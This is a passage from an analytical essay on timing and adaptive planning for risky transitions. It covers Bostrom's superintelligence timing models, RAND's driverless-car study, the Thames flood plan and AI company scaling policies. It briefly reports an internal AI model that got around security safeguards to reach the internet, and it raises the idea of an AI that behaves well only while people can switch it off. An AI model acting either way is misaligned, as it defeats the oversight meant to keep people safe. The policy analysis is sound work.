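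This is useful evidence that the presentation can change what people choose. But it doesn't show that robust strategies turn out better, because a robust choice would count as a success in the experiment even if a less robust one would have done more good in practice. The evidence from water planning is also encouraging but indirect. In the Colorado River study, the method reportedly helped parties with competing interests agree on what could go wrong and how to respond.

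For long-term decisions, better evidence is hard to get because the method is only a few decades old and the outcomes of many policies it has informed are still far off. Mogensen and Thorstad also argue that conventional forecasting's poor record under deep uncertainty is a reason to try something else, but not a reason to favour this method over the alternatives. They conclude that the case for robust satisficing has to rest mainly on whether its principles seem right.

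Building a suitable model is often too expensive for the organisations that might use one. Analysts have tried to develop cheaper models, for example by building simple ones from expert judgment, but simple models are more likely to leave out something important.

Running more simulations cannot reveal a failure that the model is unable to produce, which is a particular worry for a risky transition. The designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test would probably have missed the danger however many explosions they had simulated, as long as their model left out lithium-7.

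## Going ahead now or waiting

A society that chooses *Prepare first* still has to decide how long to prepare. Each year of safety work makes the transition less dangerous, but some other disaster could strike during that year. A short calculation shows when one more year stops being worth the risk.

### The best time to stop waiting

Suppose a transition made today would end in disaster with probability *p*₀, and safety work lowers this transition risk at a continuous rate *k*. After *t* years the transition risk is *p* = *p*₀e^(−*kt*). The background risk is *m* a year, and a successful transition ends it. The chance of surviving both the wait and the transition is then

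*S*(*t*) = e^(−*mt*) × (1 − *p*₀e^(−*kt*)).

Waiting slightly longer lowers the transition risk by *kp* a year. It also adds a background risk of *m* a year, but a disaster during the wait only makes a difference if the transition would have gone well, so the expected loss is *m*(1 − *p*). The chance of survival is highest when the gain equals the loss, which happens when

*p* = *m* / (*k* + *m*).

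If the transition risk is already below this level, the society should go ahead at once.

Let *p*₀ be 20% and *k* be 0.1, so that the transition risk falls by nearly a tenth each year. With a background risk of 0.2% a year, the society should wait until the transition risk is about 2%, which takes 23 years. Its chance of survival is then 94%, compared with 80% if it goes ahead now. With a background risk of 2% a year, it should go ahead when the transition risk falls to 16.7%. That takes less than two years and raises the chance of survival by less than half a percentage point.

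| Years of waiting | Survival if background risk is 0.2% a year | Survival if background risk is 2% a year |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| 2 | 83.3% | 80.3% |
| 9 | 90.2% | 76.7% |
| 23 | 93.6% | 61.9% |
| 50 | 90.4% | 36.7% |

A society that cannot tell whether its background risk is 2% or 0.2% could use minimax regret. Waiting 23 years loses about 18 points if the risk is 2%, and waiting two years loses about 10 points if it is 0.2%. Waiting nine years is at most four points worse than the best choice in either case, though it is never the best choice itself.

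The best wait depends heavily on *k*, the speed of safety progress. With a background risk of 0.2%, it is about 8 years if *k* is 0.5 and about 39 years if *k* is 0.02. But if *k* is only 0.002, the society should not wait, because the safety work achieves too little. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* concludes that delaying superintelligence tends to reduce total existential risk if the risk from AI is high relative to the other risks. Under the formula, though, a high risk is not a reason to wait if nobody knows how to reduce it, at least for a society that will have to make the transition eventually.

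The model also assumes that safety work could eventually remove all of the transition risk. If it could remove only half of the original 20%, the best wait with a background risk of 0.2% would be about 17 years, and waiting that long would raise the chance of survival only to 85%.

Another assumption is that success ends the background risk. If success only halved the risk, the other half would remain whether or not the society waited, so it would not be a reason to go ahead sooner. With a background risk of 2%, the best wait would then be about eight years instead of under two.

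The society must also be able to choose when to go ahead. Suppose a reckless rival has a 5% chance each year of launching first, and its launch would certainly cause a disaster. That raises *m* from 0.2% to about 5.2%. The society should then go ahead at any transition risk below 34%, so it would accept the 20% risk immediately. The rival may be reasoning the same way about the society, and then both will hurry, although both would be safer if neither did.

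### Counting the deaths of people now alive

In this model only the survival of the whole society matters, so deaths from ordinary causes during the wait make no difference. Bostrom counts those deaths in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, which takes a person-affecting view and so considers only the interests of people who already exist. He leaves the impersonal view, which also considers everyone who might exist later, for future work.

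Bostrom prefers to compare AI development to heart surgery, whereas its critics often compare it to Russian roulette. A patient deciding when to have the operation would ask whether a more skilful surgeon might soon be available, how much healthier they would be afterwards, and how much risk they could tolerate. Bostrom adds such considerations one at a time in a series of models.

The simplest model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. People now alive have about 40 years left on average. Bostrom supposes that superintelligence would cure ageing and hold everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07%. Life expectancy would then be 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching increases life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which means *x* must be below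 about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

The next model allows for delay. It works like the survival calculation above, except that the main cost of waiting is now each person's own risk of death, which Bostrom sets at one in 40, or 2.5% a year. These are some of the best waiting times:

| Yearly fall in AI risk | Initial risk 5% | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 80% | Initial risk 99% |
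|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | none | none | none | none | never launch |
| 1% | none | none | none | 14.3 years | 35.5 years |
| 10% | none | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.9 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.9 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

If the risk is 50% and falls by only 1% a year, launching immediately maximizes life expectancy. Long waits make sense only when the initial risk is very high and safety work makes slow but useful progress.

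Bostrom then adds three considerations. Discounting gives less weight to later years of life, which makes living for centuries much less appealing and usually lengthens the best wait. A better quality of life after the launch shortens it. The third consideration is diminishing returns, meaning that ten extra years are worth more to someone who would otherwise live 30 years than to someone who would otherwise live 1,390. In Bostrom's main version, the value of a life is proportional to its length (after discounting and adjusting for quality) raised to the power 0.74. Doubling this adjusted length makes the life only about 1.67 times as valuable, so a person would refuse a coin toss between doubling it and dying at once.

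| Model, each adding to the one before | Risk 20%, falling 10% a year | Risk 50%, falling 10% a year | Risk 50%, falling 1% a year |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Years of life only | 8 months | 9.4 years | none |
| Discounting at 3% a year | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 29.1 years |
| Life twice as good after launch | none | 6.7 years | none |
| Diminishing returns | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 4.4 years |

The risk at launch remains high in many of these cases. Under the last model, a 50% risk that falls by 10% a year is still 20.6% at the best launch date, and one that falls by 1% a year is 47.9%.

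However good the future would be, a short wait can be better than launching at once, because people have to live to see that future, and if the risk is high enough, waiting improves their chances. Without discounting, the highest risk worth taking immediately approaches *m* / (*k* + *m*) as the value of success grows without limit, the same threshold as in the survival model. With Bostrom's mortality rate and a risk that falls by 10% a year, that limit is about 19%.

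### How many people die during a delay

A constant mortality rate of 2.5% a year makes waiting look worse than it is. Among about eight billion people, that rate would mean well over 500,000 deaths a day, but Bostrom puts the actual number at 170,000, or about 0.75% of the population a year. The rates differ because most people now alive are fairly young and will die decades from now, whereas the model applies the same death rate from the start.

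The difference matters because the best launch date depends on how many people would die in the next year of waiting, not on how long they will live on average. If the mortality rate in Bostrom's simplest timing model is 0.75%, a 20% risk that falls by 10% a year justifies a wait of about 11 years instead of 8 months. (The true figure would be somewhat lower, because the death rate among people now alive will rise as they age.)

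The average also hides large differences between people. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country already has a risk of death as low as the one Bostrom expects superintelligence to bring to everyone. If only length of life matters, for many years that person has nothing to gain from hurrying. A seriously ill 80-year-old may gain a great deal. Bostrom recognises this conflict and argues that giving extra weight to the worst off would favour an earlier launch, since people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and often cannot wait as long.

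Bostrom also considers the view that a life of about seventy years is already full and further years add little. This would favour a later launch, since the young would risk losing a normal lifespan and the old would gain less. He rejects this view, partly because the illness and loneliness that now usually come with old age may be the only reason people undervalue extra years. In one study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, more than two-thirds would give up at most a month of a remaining year for excellent health.

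### Fast to capability, then a short pause

Bostrom's more detailed models distinguish between being able to launch superintelligence and actually launching it. Once the system exists, safety researchers can study it directly instead of only its weaker predecessors, and can perhaps use it to help with their work. Bostrom therefore expects a burst of safety progress at that point, followed by diminishing returns.

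In the main scenarios, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first 0.3 years after the system is ready, then 25% a year for one year, 5% or 10% a year for the next five years, and 2% a year after that. If the system were ready today and the risk fell by 5% a year during the five-year period, the best pause would be 3.6 months for an initial risk of 5%, 1.3 years for a risk of 20% or 50%, and 6.3 years for a risk of 80% or more.

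These pauses, like many in Bostrom's other scenarios, end exactly when one of the assumed periods of progress ends. The advice to pause briefly therefore comes largely from the assumption that rapid progress will be brief. If rapid progress lasted five years instead of a little over one, the recommended pause would probably be much longer. Nobody has yet studied a finished superintelligence, so there is little evidence about how long the rapid progress would last.

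In the model, the best plan can also be to speed up before the system is ready. Suppose the system would normally take ten years to build, with the risk falling by 5% a year during that time. If the initial risk is 50%, the best plan is to skip those ten years if possible, build the system immediately and then pause for 1.3 years. The risk at launch is then about 26%. Taking the full ten years and then pausing for 1.3 years would lower it to about 16%, so the best plan adds about ten percentage points to the risk of killing everyone in order to launch ten years sooner.

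Bostrom sums up the advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He adds that the models alone don't support any particular policy, because nobody fully controls the date and a badly designed pause could backfire, for example by pushing research into secret military projects. The length of the pause should also depend on conditions at the time. If ordinary mortality doubled just as the system became ready, the best pause for a 20% risk would fall from 1.3 years to under seven months. If medicine without superintelligence had already cut mortality to one in 1,400 a year, the best pause for a 50% risk would rise from 1.3 to 6.3 years, or to almost 15 years with a lower discount rate.

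One commenter on the paper's online version complained that Bostrom never estimates how likely such medical progress is, although it could greatly change the answer. The criticism is fair, because in the simplest timing model, raising people's remaining life expectancy from 40 to 80 years would lengthen the best wait for a 20% risk from 8 months to more than six years. Bostrom replied to a similar comment that progress against ageing would be a good reason to wait longer, but that it has been slow so far.

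### Who consents to the operation?

A surgical patient can refuse the operation, but someone who objects to superintelligence would bear the risk anyway. In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Haggstrom objects that Bostrom writes nothing about consent. Haggstrom thinks a solid majority of the world's population should consent before anyone goes ahead. He does not require everyone on Earth to agree, because that would amount to a ban.

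Haggstrom also doubts that the models represent what people want. He expects most people would be appalled by an offer of a thousand-year life in exchange for even a 1% chance that AI kills everyone in 2030. A defender of the models could answer that people are confused about their own interests, but Haggstrom considers it unacceptable paternalism to impose the gamble on them for that reason.

When a commenter made a similar point about patients' preferences, Bostrom replied that patients normally make the final decision, but it can still help to analyse the options for them. In the same way, one can work out which launch date would serve people's interests without deciding who should choose it. This is a reasonable defence of doing the calculation, but the comparison with surgery still fails because the calculation cannot justify imposing the operation on people who would refuse it.

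Another commenter pointed out that the models leave out fates worse than death, such as permanent servitude to whoever controls the AI. The simplest timing model can include them. Suppose a fifth of failures would be as bad as success would be good. Those failures count double, so a 20% risk affects the decision as much as a 24% risk without them would. If the risk falls by 10% a year, the best wait lengthens from 8 months to about 2.4 years.

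Some readers thought the person-affecting view was too implausible to be worth modelling. Bostrom replied that he doesn't endorse it as the whole truth but thinks it may be one part of a more complex moral view, and that when ethics is complicated it helps to examine one part at a time. He added that governments do much more for their present citizens than for people who might live far in the future. A critic answered that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to human extinction so long as everyone now alive is happy. The critic seems right, since few voters would be indifferent to extinction even if it caused no early deaths.

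Haggstrom suspects that the narrow scope lets Bostrom deny responsibility for reckless conclusions. The paper states its limits clearly in the title, near the beginning and in the conclusion. But the commenter who raised patients' preferences expected people to quote the surgery comparison and the "swift to harbor" slogan without those limits, and Bostrom agreed that this was plausible.

### What changes when future generations count

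A failed operation kills one patient, but a failed launch of superintelligence could kill everyone alive and prevent later generations from existing. One commenter illustrated this by comparing two scenarios. In the first, superintelligence has a 97% chance of killing everyone and a 3% chance of giving everyone a very long life. In the second, it is certain to kill 97% of people and give the rest a very long life. Life expectancy is the same in both. The second sounds monstrous, but it leaves survivors who could rebuild, so anyone who cares about future generations should think the first is even worse.

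Bostrom replied that the 97% figure was meant to show only what risk would leave life expectancy higher, not what risk is acceptable. He also suggested that deliberately killing a random part of the population might be wrong in a way that allowing technology to develop is not. That difference may explain why the massacre sounds monstrous, but it doesn't answer the point about survivors, which depends only on outcomes.

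If only human survival counts, as under maxipok, the relevant background risk is the yearly chance of existential catastrophe, and ordinary deaths are left out. The survival formula shows how much the answer depends on whose deaths count. The table again uses a transition risk that starts at 20%, with *k* at 0.1.

| What counts as the background risk | Yearly rate | Best wait |
|---|---:|---:|
| Natural causes of human extinction | 1 in 870,000 | 98 years |
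| All causes of existential catastrophe (invented figure) | 0.2% | 23 years |
| Deaths of individuals at the present rate | 0.75% | 11 years |
| Deaths of individuals at Bostrom's rate | 2.5% | none |

The natural rate is the upper estimate that Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite. Nobody knows the rate for all causes. If it were as high as 2.5%, perhaps because of engineered diseases, someone who cared only about humanity's survival would have as much reason to hurry as Bostrom's patient. The case for a long wait therefore depends both on caring about future people and on the world being fairly safe without superintelligence.

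Most people presumably care about both present and future generations. Suppose Bostrom's mortality rate is right, the yearly risk of existential catastrophe is 0.2%, and humanity's survival is worth as much for the sake of future generations as a 1,400-year life for everyone now alive. If the transition risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, the best wait is about six years. If future generations count for ten times as much, the best wait is about eighteen years.

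The commenter who proposed the pair of gambles tried a different compromise, asking how long people would wait if they were willing to give up a tenth of their life expectancy for future generations. In the same case, the launch moved from 8 months to 11 years. Life expectancy fell from 1,120 to 1,008 years, but the risk at launch fell from about 19% to 6%. Every launch date in Bostrom's first timing table moved at least four years later. So even a fairly modest concern for future people can change the recommendation from hurrying to waiting about a decade.

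The same commenter worried that a society which repeated the calculation each year would postpone the launch forever, because the people alive each time would still have about 40 years left. But in the basic model, the transition risk falls as the society waits, so it would launch on the date it first chose. Bostrom mentions a more realistic way for a pause to become permanent. Powerful people are seldom very old or very sick, so those in charge may always prefer to wait a few more decades, and by then others like them will have replaced them.

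### Releasing driverless cars before they are perfect

The choice between going ahead and waiting also arises for technologies that fail often but on a small scale. In 2017, Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND asked how safe automated vehicles should be before people can buy them. They compared releasing the cars at 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until the cars were 75% or 90% safer, and estimated the lives saved over 15 and 30 years.

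RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) compares releasing self-driving cars early with waiting for them to improve further. It models 500 possible futures, which vary in how fast the cars improve, how quickly people buy them, how much people drive and how safe ordinary cars become. Early release saved more lives than waiting in most of these futures in the short term, and in all of them in the long term. Over 30 years, the difference could be hundreds of thousands of lives.

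In one illustrative future, cars that are 10% safer than human drivers go on sale in 2020. They are about 90% safer by 2035, account for 80% of the miles driven in the United States by 2060, and save 1.1 million lives by 2070. In another, regulators require the cars to be nearly perfect, so they do not go on sale until 2040. People then adopt them faster, but the cars save only 580,000 lives by 2070.

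Kalra and Groves stress that the cars improve by driving, so keeping them off the road slows their progress. This reverses the basic timing model's assumption that risk falls while people wait. But faster learning may not explain most of the difference between these two futures. Early release makes the cars nearly perfect in 2035, only five years earlier than they would be without it. The 20-year head start in replacing ordinary cars probably matters more, because replacing them is slow.

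The advantage of early release in all 500 futures is impressive, but the range of futures depends on the model. Kalra herself warned that a public backlash against a crash could bring the whole industry to a halt, and she thought the best standard was probably somewhere between slightly better than average and nearly perfect. (Her husband was the president of a company developing automated vehicles, which RAND disclosed, adding that neither he nor his employers had influenced the report.)

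Neither illustrative future came about. Companies such as Waymo ran their own fleets in selected cities and expanded gradually, instead of selling slightly safer cars to everyone in 2020. Waymo reports far fewer injury crashes than human drivers have over the same distance. Deaths are harder to compare because there is only a little over one death per 100 million miles driven on American roads. A fleet therefore has to cover several hundred million miles before its record provides much evidence about fatal crashes.

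There have also been setbacks. Waymo has recalled its software several times, and its rival Cruise fared much worse. In October 2023, one of Cruise's driverless cars in San Francisco hit a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path, then dragged her along the road. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits, and the company halted driverless rides nationwide. Its owner, General Motors, stopped funding the robotaxi business the following year. The backlash that Kalra feared helped to end Cruise's service, but the industry survived and Waymo kept expanding.

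### Why one irreversible failure is different

Going ahead early is much easier to defend for self-driving cars than for superintelligence. A self-driving car that is 10% safer than a human driver reduces deaths from the day it replaces that driver. But a society that makes a transition with a 20% risk of disaster takes on that risk all at once, and it is a hundred times the 0.2% background risk the society would have faced that year.

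Mistakes about cars are also limited in size. Suppose regulators approve a self-driving car that turns out to be 10% more dangerous than a human driver, and it accounts for 1% of the miles driven in the United States. At the 2016 level of about 37,000 road deaths a year, it would cause about 37 extra deaths annually. That is a serious harm, but injury crashes are common enough that regulators would probably notice the problem within a year or so and could withdraw the car. If a transition killed everyone because its risk had been underestimated, nobody would be left to correct the mistake.

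Whether the harm would come from many separate failures or a single one also matters. A thousand independent trials, each with a 20% chance of killing one person, cause 200 deaths on average, and so does a single event with a 20% chance of killing a thousand people. But people can stop the trials or make them safer after the first few deaths, so the actual number should be much lower than 200. The single event gives them no opportunity to learn from failure, and the survival formula assumes an event of this kind.

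Even with cars, the failures aren't completely independent. A whole fleet may run the same software, so one flaw can affect thousands of cars on the same day. Releasing cars city by city limits the damage, as long as the flaw shows up in the first city before the cars spread to the rest.

AI may resemble cars for much of its development. If companies introduce it gradually and people can survive the harm early systems cause, releasing those systems could reveal flaws that laboratory tests would miss. But finding those flaws helps with the most dangerous step only if later systems fail in similar ways. An AI system that behaves well only while people can switch it off could have an excellent record until it causes a disaster.

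## Plans that change when warning signs appear

A society can leave some decisions until later. If it can undo its first step and learns something by taking it, it may succeed more often than it would with any fixed plan.

### The value of being able to turn back

Suppose the society in the running example considers a new strategy, *Pilot*, in which it introduces the technology on a small scale for a year, in a form it can withdraw. If a serious fault appears, the society withdraws the technology and prepares, as under *Prepare first*. Otherwise it expands the technology's use. The society loses 5 points for the pilot year.

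In E and R no fault appears, so the society expands and scores 95 or 65. (This assumes that the rival in R needs more than a year to act.) In M, the pilot reveals the fault 80% of the time, and the society then scores 65. The rest of the time it misses the fault, expands and scores 0. These are the results if the probabilities are 50% for E, 30% for M and 20% for R:

| Strategy | Probability of success | Average score |
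|---|---:|---:|
| Pilot | 94% | 76.1 |
| Prepare first | 80% | 63 |
| Go now | 70% | 64 |
| Stop | 0% | 28 |

*Pilot* does better than committing to the technology at once or refusing it. But if the society started small and learned nothing from the pilot, its best choice afterwards would be to expand anyway, for an average of 60.5, which is worse than *Go now*. The other 15.6 points of *Pilot*'s average are option value, the gain from keeping a choice open until better information arrives.

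The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher described this gain in a 1974 paper on whether to develop wild land, and Claude Henry independently reached a similar result that year. Even someone who doesn't mind taking risks will build too often if they compare only the average benefits of building and preserving, because people can still build on wild land later but cannot easily turn a built-up area back into wilderness.

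Waiting can close off choices, even though people often cite option value as a reason to wait. If the pilot took so long that the rival in R acted first, the pilot's probability of success would fall to 74%, below that of *Prepare first*.

### Mapping the routes between actions

In 2013, Marjolijn Haasnoot and colleagues turned this idea into a planning method called dynamic adaptive policy pathways. They developed it for Dutch water management, where engineers must build for a future sea level that nobody can predict.

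Planners start by asking under what conditions each action would stop working. A sea wall, for example, might protect against a rise of up to 60 centimetres. They state the limit as a condition rather than a date because people who disagree about whether the sea will rise that far by 2050 or by 2090 can still agree on how much the wall can withstand.

The planners then draw something like a metro map. Each action is a line that ends where the action stops working, and the stations are points where people can change to another action. Some changes are possible in only one direction. In the running example, the society can move from *Stop* to *Prepare first*, and from there to *Go now*, but it may be unable to return from *Go now*. The map also shows what people must do early to keep a later route open, such as reserving land for a future barrier.

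Finally, the planners choose signposts (the measurements they will watch) and triggers (the values at which the plan switches to a different action). For *Prepare first*, the signpost might be the rival's test programme, and the trigger might be its first full-scale test. After that test, the society would launch with whatever safety work it had finished. Robust Decision Making can help with these choices because its simulations identify conditions under which a plan fails, and these are natural things to watch for.

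### The Thames Estuary plan

Britain's Environment Agency has used this approach to protect London from flooding. The city's main defence is the Thames Barrier, a row of movable gates that has held back tidal surges since 1982. The agency's Thames Estuary 2100 plan, adopted in 2012, assumed the sea would rise about 90 centimetres by 2100 but also considered an extreme case of 2.7 metres. Building for the extreme case immediately would have been very expensive and perhaps unnecessary. The agency decided instead to maintain and improve the existing defences, reserve land for larger ones, and watch ten indicators, including sea level, the condition of the walls and how often the barrier closes.

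The number of times the Thames Barrier closes each year is an example of a trigger for changing a plan. Engineers want to keep it below about 50, because more closures would leave too little time for maintenance. As the sea rises, the barrier has to close more often against high tides. The plan is to stop closing it for river floods, probably around the mid-2030s, so parts of west London will need other protection by then.

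However, a single year's reading can be misleading. The Thames Barrier closed 50 times in the very wet winter of 2013–14, mostly because of river floods, and then only a few times in each of the next several winters. An agency that reacted to that winter alone would have changed its plan decades too early.

The first full review led to an updated plan in 2023, which moved the deadline for raising the walls upstream of the barrier from 2065 to 2050. The updated plan also requires a decision by 2040 on how to upgrade or replace the barrier, so that the new defences are ready by 2070. The review did what it was meant to do, but moving a deadline is fairly easy. The plan will be harder to follow when a government has to pay for a new barrier that London may not need for another thirty years.

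### How triggers fail

A trigger is useful only if it comes long enough before the disaster for people to respond. Responding includes noticing the sign, agreeing on what it means, deciding what to do and doing it.

Suppose a defence fails once the sea has risen by 80 centimetres, and replacing it takes 30 years. If the sea rises by 1 centimetre a year, work must start by the time the rise reaches 50 centimetres. But if the rise then speeds up to 2 centimetres a year, the defence fails after 15 years, with its replacement half built. A cautious planner would therefore use the fastest plausible rate:

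trigger level = level at which the defence fails − (fastest rate × response time).

At a sea-level rise of 2 centimetres a year, the trigger would be 20 centimetres. If the sea kept rising at half that speed, the new defence would be ready 30 years early, and the society would have paid for protection it did not yet need.

Sometimes no trigger is early enough, because the first clear sign of danger is the disaster itself. In other cases the warning comes before the disaster, but people cannot undo the step that caused the danger. For example, engineers will still know how to build a product after a government withdraws it.

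Ambiguous signs can also cause false alarms, as when the pilot in the running example shows a fault that isn't there. In E a false alarm only delays success, but in R it gives the rival time to act first. With a 20% chance of a false alarm, the probability of success falls from 94% to 90%. A more sensitive test that caught 95% of real faults but gave false alarms half the time would lower it to 88.5%, so the test that misses the fewest faults isn't always the best. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) adds that false alarms damage a trigger's credibility and create pressure to relax it.

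People may also see the warning clearly but have reasons not to act on it. For example, a company that profits from a technology usually knows more about its dangers than the regulator does, but has less reason to stop it.

### A free zone with a hard limit

In *Robust Technology Regulation*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024) study how to regulate a developer who learns privately, as development goes on, whether a technology is beneficial or harmful. The regulator starts with the same beliefs as the developer and knows what the developer stands to gain, but doesn't know whether, what or how quickly the developer will learn. Koh and Sanguanmoo look for the policy with the best guaranteed payoff, where a policy's guaranteed payoff is its average payoff if the developer learns in the way least favourable to that policy.

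The answer is to charge a fixed fee for taking part, add no further tax on development up to a certain level, and ban development beyond that level. This resembles the "regulatory sandboxes" in which many governments let firms test new financial products.

An invented example shows why it works. Suppose a technology has an 80% chance of being beneficial. If it is, each step of development gives the developer 10 points and the public 10 points. If it is harmful, the developer loses the square of the number of steps (16 points after four steps), and the public loses four times as much. If nobody learns more about the technology, the developer does best by taking 20 steps, whereas 5 would be best for the public. Without regulation, the developer takes 20 steps, and the public loses 160 points on average.

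Koh and Sanguanmoo set the limit where the combined payoff is highest under the starting beliefs, which here is 8 steps. The fee is 51.2 points, which is what the developer expects to gain from those steps. The public also gains 12.8 points from the technology itself, so its guaranteed average is 64 points.

Before the limit, the developer is free to respond to what it learns. If it becomes pessimistic enough to want to stop, the public would want it to stop too, because the public is always more cautious. But a tax on each step could make the developer stop when the public would prefer it to continue.

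The developer and the public may disagree about going past the limit of 8 steps. Ignoring anything it might learn later, the developer would continue if it thought the technology was at least 62% likely to be beneficial, but the public would want at least 86%. The regulator cannot tell whether a developer who wants to continue is 70% or 95% confident, so it stops both. It therefore sometimes blocks a good technology to keep the guarantee.

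No policy can guarantee more than this, because the developer might learn nothing and would then never pay more than it expects to gain. Under the fee and the limit, learning nothing is also the worst case for the public, since anything the developer learns can only lead it to stop early when stopping is better for everyone.

Koh and Sanguanmoo show that, without a firm limit or a tax that rises steeply enough to act as one, the public's losses can be unlimited. The worst case is a danger that only a disaster can reveal. As long as no disaster happens, the developer grows steadily more confident, by just enough to keep going.

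The regulator can also move the limit as it learns, which makes the limit a kind of trigger. But the regulator should respond only to its own evidence, not to the developer's assurances, so its expertise is very valuable.

Some of the assumptions matter a lot for risky transitions. The developer must always want at least as much development as the regulator, which may be false when the regulator is a government that is racing a rival state and wants more development than its own companies do. The regulator must also be able to measure development and enforce the limit. Finally, the fee counts as a benefit to the public, which raises the limit in the example to 8 steps from the 5 that would be best for the public without the fee. Money does little to compensate for extinction, and the less the public values the fee, the closer the limit should be to 5.

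The most important simplification is that there is only one developer. If a rival outside the regulator's reach can carry on, the limit may only change who takes the dangerous step.

### If-then commitments at AI companies

AI companies have tried to set such limits for themselves. In September 2023 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published a Responsible Scaling Policy based on triggers. If a model became able to, say, substantially help people make biological weapons, the company would need to have certain safeguards in place or pause development and deployment. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, reports that 11 other companies have since adopted similar frameworks.

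In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped its commitment to pause regardless of what its competitors do. It kept its existing safeguards and added regular public risk reports and a list of nonbinding safety goals.

Anthropic (2026) found its thresholds far more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either. It supported a large laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still ambiguous. Such studies also take so long that more powerful models are available before they finish.

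Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting, notes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that Anthropic turned on stronger safeguards in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. Nine months later, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky calls this gap a "grey zone". A company that pauses when it can't demonstrate safety may do so long before it can convince anyone else of the danger, and he thinks people would mostly see such a pause as crying wolf. Waiting for convincing evidence of danger, though, may mean acting too late.

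The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to notice when a model had crossed a threshold. Williams and Freund explain that Anthropic made that judgment itself, and that declaring a threshold crossed could have meant very costly safeguards or even a pause.

### When only one competitor stops

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues mainly that the total risk depends on every developer. If a careful company pauses and the others don't, the least careful ones set the pace, and the company that paused can no longer do safety research on the most advanced systems.

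Suppose a careful company's system would have a 10% chance of causing a disaster and a careless rival's 20%, and whoever finishes first determines the outcome. If the careful company is ahead and pauses alone, the risk rises from 10% to 20%. If both pause until they have done more safety work, it might fall to 5%. On these invented numbers, the company is right to refuse to pause alone while wanting everyone to pause.

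But the argument assumes the rival's behaviour doesn't depend on what the careful company does. If the rival is hurrying mainly to keep up, a pause might let it slow down and bring its own risk below 10%, which would make pausing alone safer. Anthropic's chief executive accepts part of this point in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), where he writes that a leading company can pull others towards better safety practices but also speeds up the whole field by being ahead. Nobody has measured which effect is larger.

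Anthropic still commits to delaying development in two situations. The first is when it has or will soon have a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. It would then delay until it could make a strong argument that it had contained the catastrophic risk. The second is when it has strong evidence that all the competitors with such models can make that argument. It would then delay until it matched them. Neither commitment applies in a close race against a careless competitor, which is probably when a pause would be most valuable and require the greatest sacrifice.

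If every company adopted the second commitment, they could all end up safe, since each would have to match the others, or all end up unsafe, with each waiting for the others to improve first. Conditional promises can hold an agreement together only after someone has acted first.

Many critics object less to the new policy than to the breaking of the old one. A commenter under *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on the forum LessWrong argued that a company has not committed to pausing if it can change the commitment at any time. The commenter also recalled Anthropic employees saying, on more than a dozen occasions, that the policy bound the company to the mast. Karnofsky replied that the policy always allowed for revision, including when competitors did not make similar commitments, but conceded that Anthropic is responsible for the impression that it was binding. By late May, Anthropic had issued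 three more versions.

Williams and Freund were initially rather negative about the change, but came to prefer that Anthropic say honestly what it would do rather than make a promise it probably wouldn't keep. They still see a loss, because a pause would have been a credible sign that Anthropic thought the danger was serious, and might have pushed governments to act. If Anthropic reports a high risk but carries on, the report is unlikely to have the same effect. They also worry that other companies will weaken their own commitments without becoming more open in return.

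Nine months later, in November 2026, Anthropic did slow down on its own, delaying training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that the company described the delay as a precaution and not a response to an incident. OpenAI had delayed training in September, after one of its internal models got around security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet.

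Anthropic also began a trial of a 14-day waiting period before it uses a more advanced model to help develop the next one. Amodei wants governments to require a longer wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days. The forecaster Eli Lifland estimated how much time these measures would gain:

| Measure | Median delay |
|---|---|
| Six-week delay in training, with other research continuing | 2 to 3 days until dangerous capabilities arrive |
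| 14-day wait, kept up throughout | about 2 weeks until AI fully automates AI research |
| 60- to 90-day wait required by law | about 2 months until AI fully automates AI research |

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, stresses that the estimates for the legal requirement are very uncertain, and suspects that the figure for the six-week delay is slightly too low. But the general point, that stopping one activity gains little time if the company's researchers can keep making progress on the others, is convincing. A trigger therefore needs to stop the work that creates the danger.

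The November delay also shows that a company can pause without having promised to. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% after the announcement, so investors at least did not punish it. But a discretionary pause is a much weaker safeguard than a trigger set in advance. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that it could not build AI safely, but outsiders cannot observe a belief, and the people who would have to change their minds have a great deal to lose by doing so.

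Mengesha proposes that a public authority keep a register of if-then plans from AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies. Each organization would state what would trigger it to act, what it would do and what resources it had set aside, and could lose a bond if it failed to act when its trigger was met. Companies would then know more about how their competitors would respond. This matters because people cooperate less when they are unsure where the danger begins. In climate-game experiments that Mengesha cites, players who wanted to cooperate still invested too little to avoid a catastrophe when they did not know its threshold.

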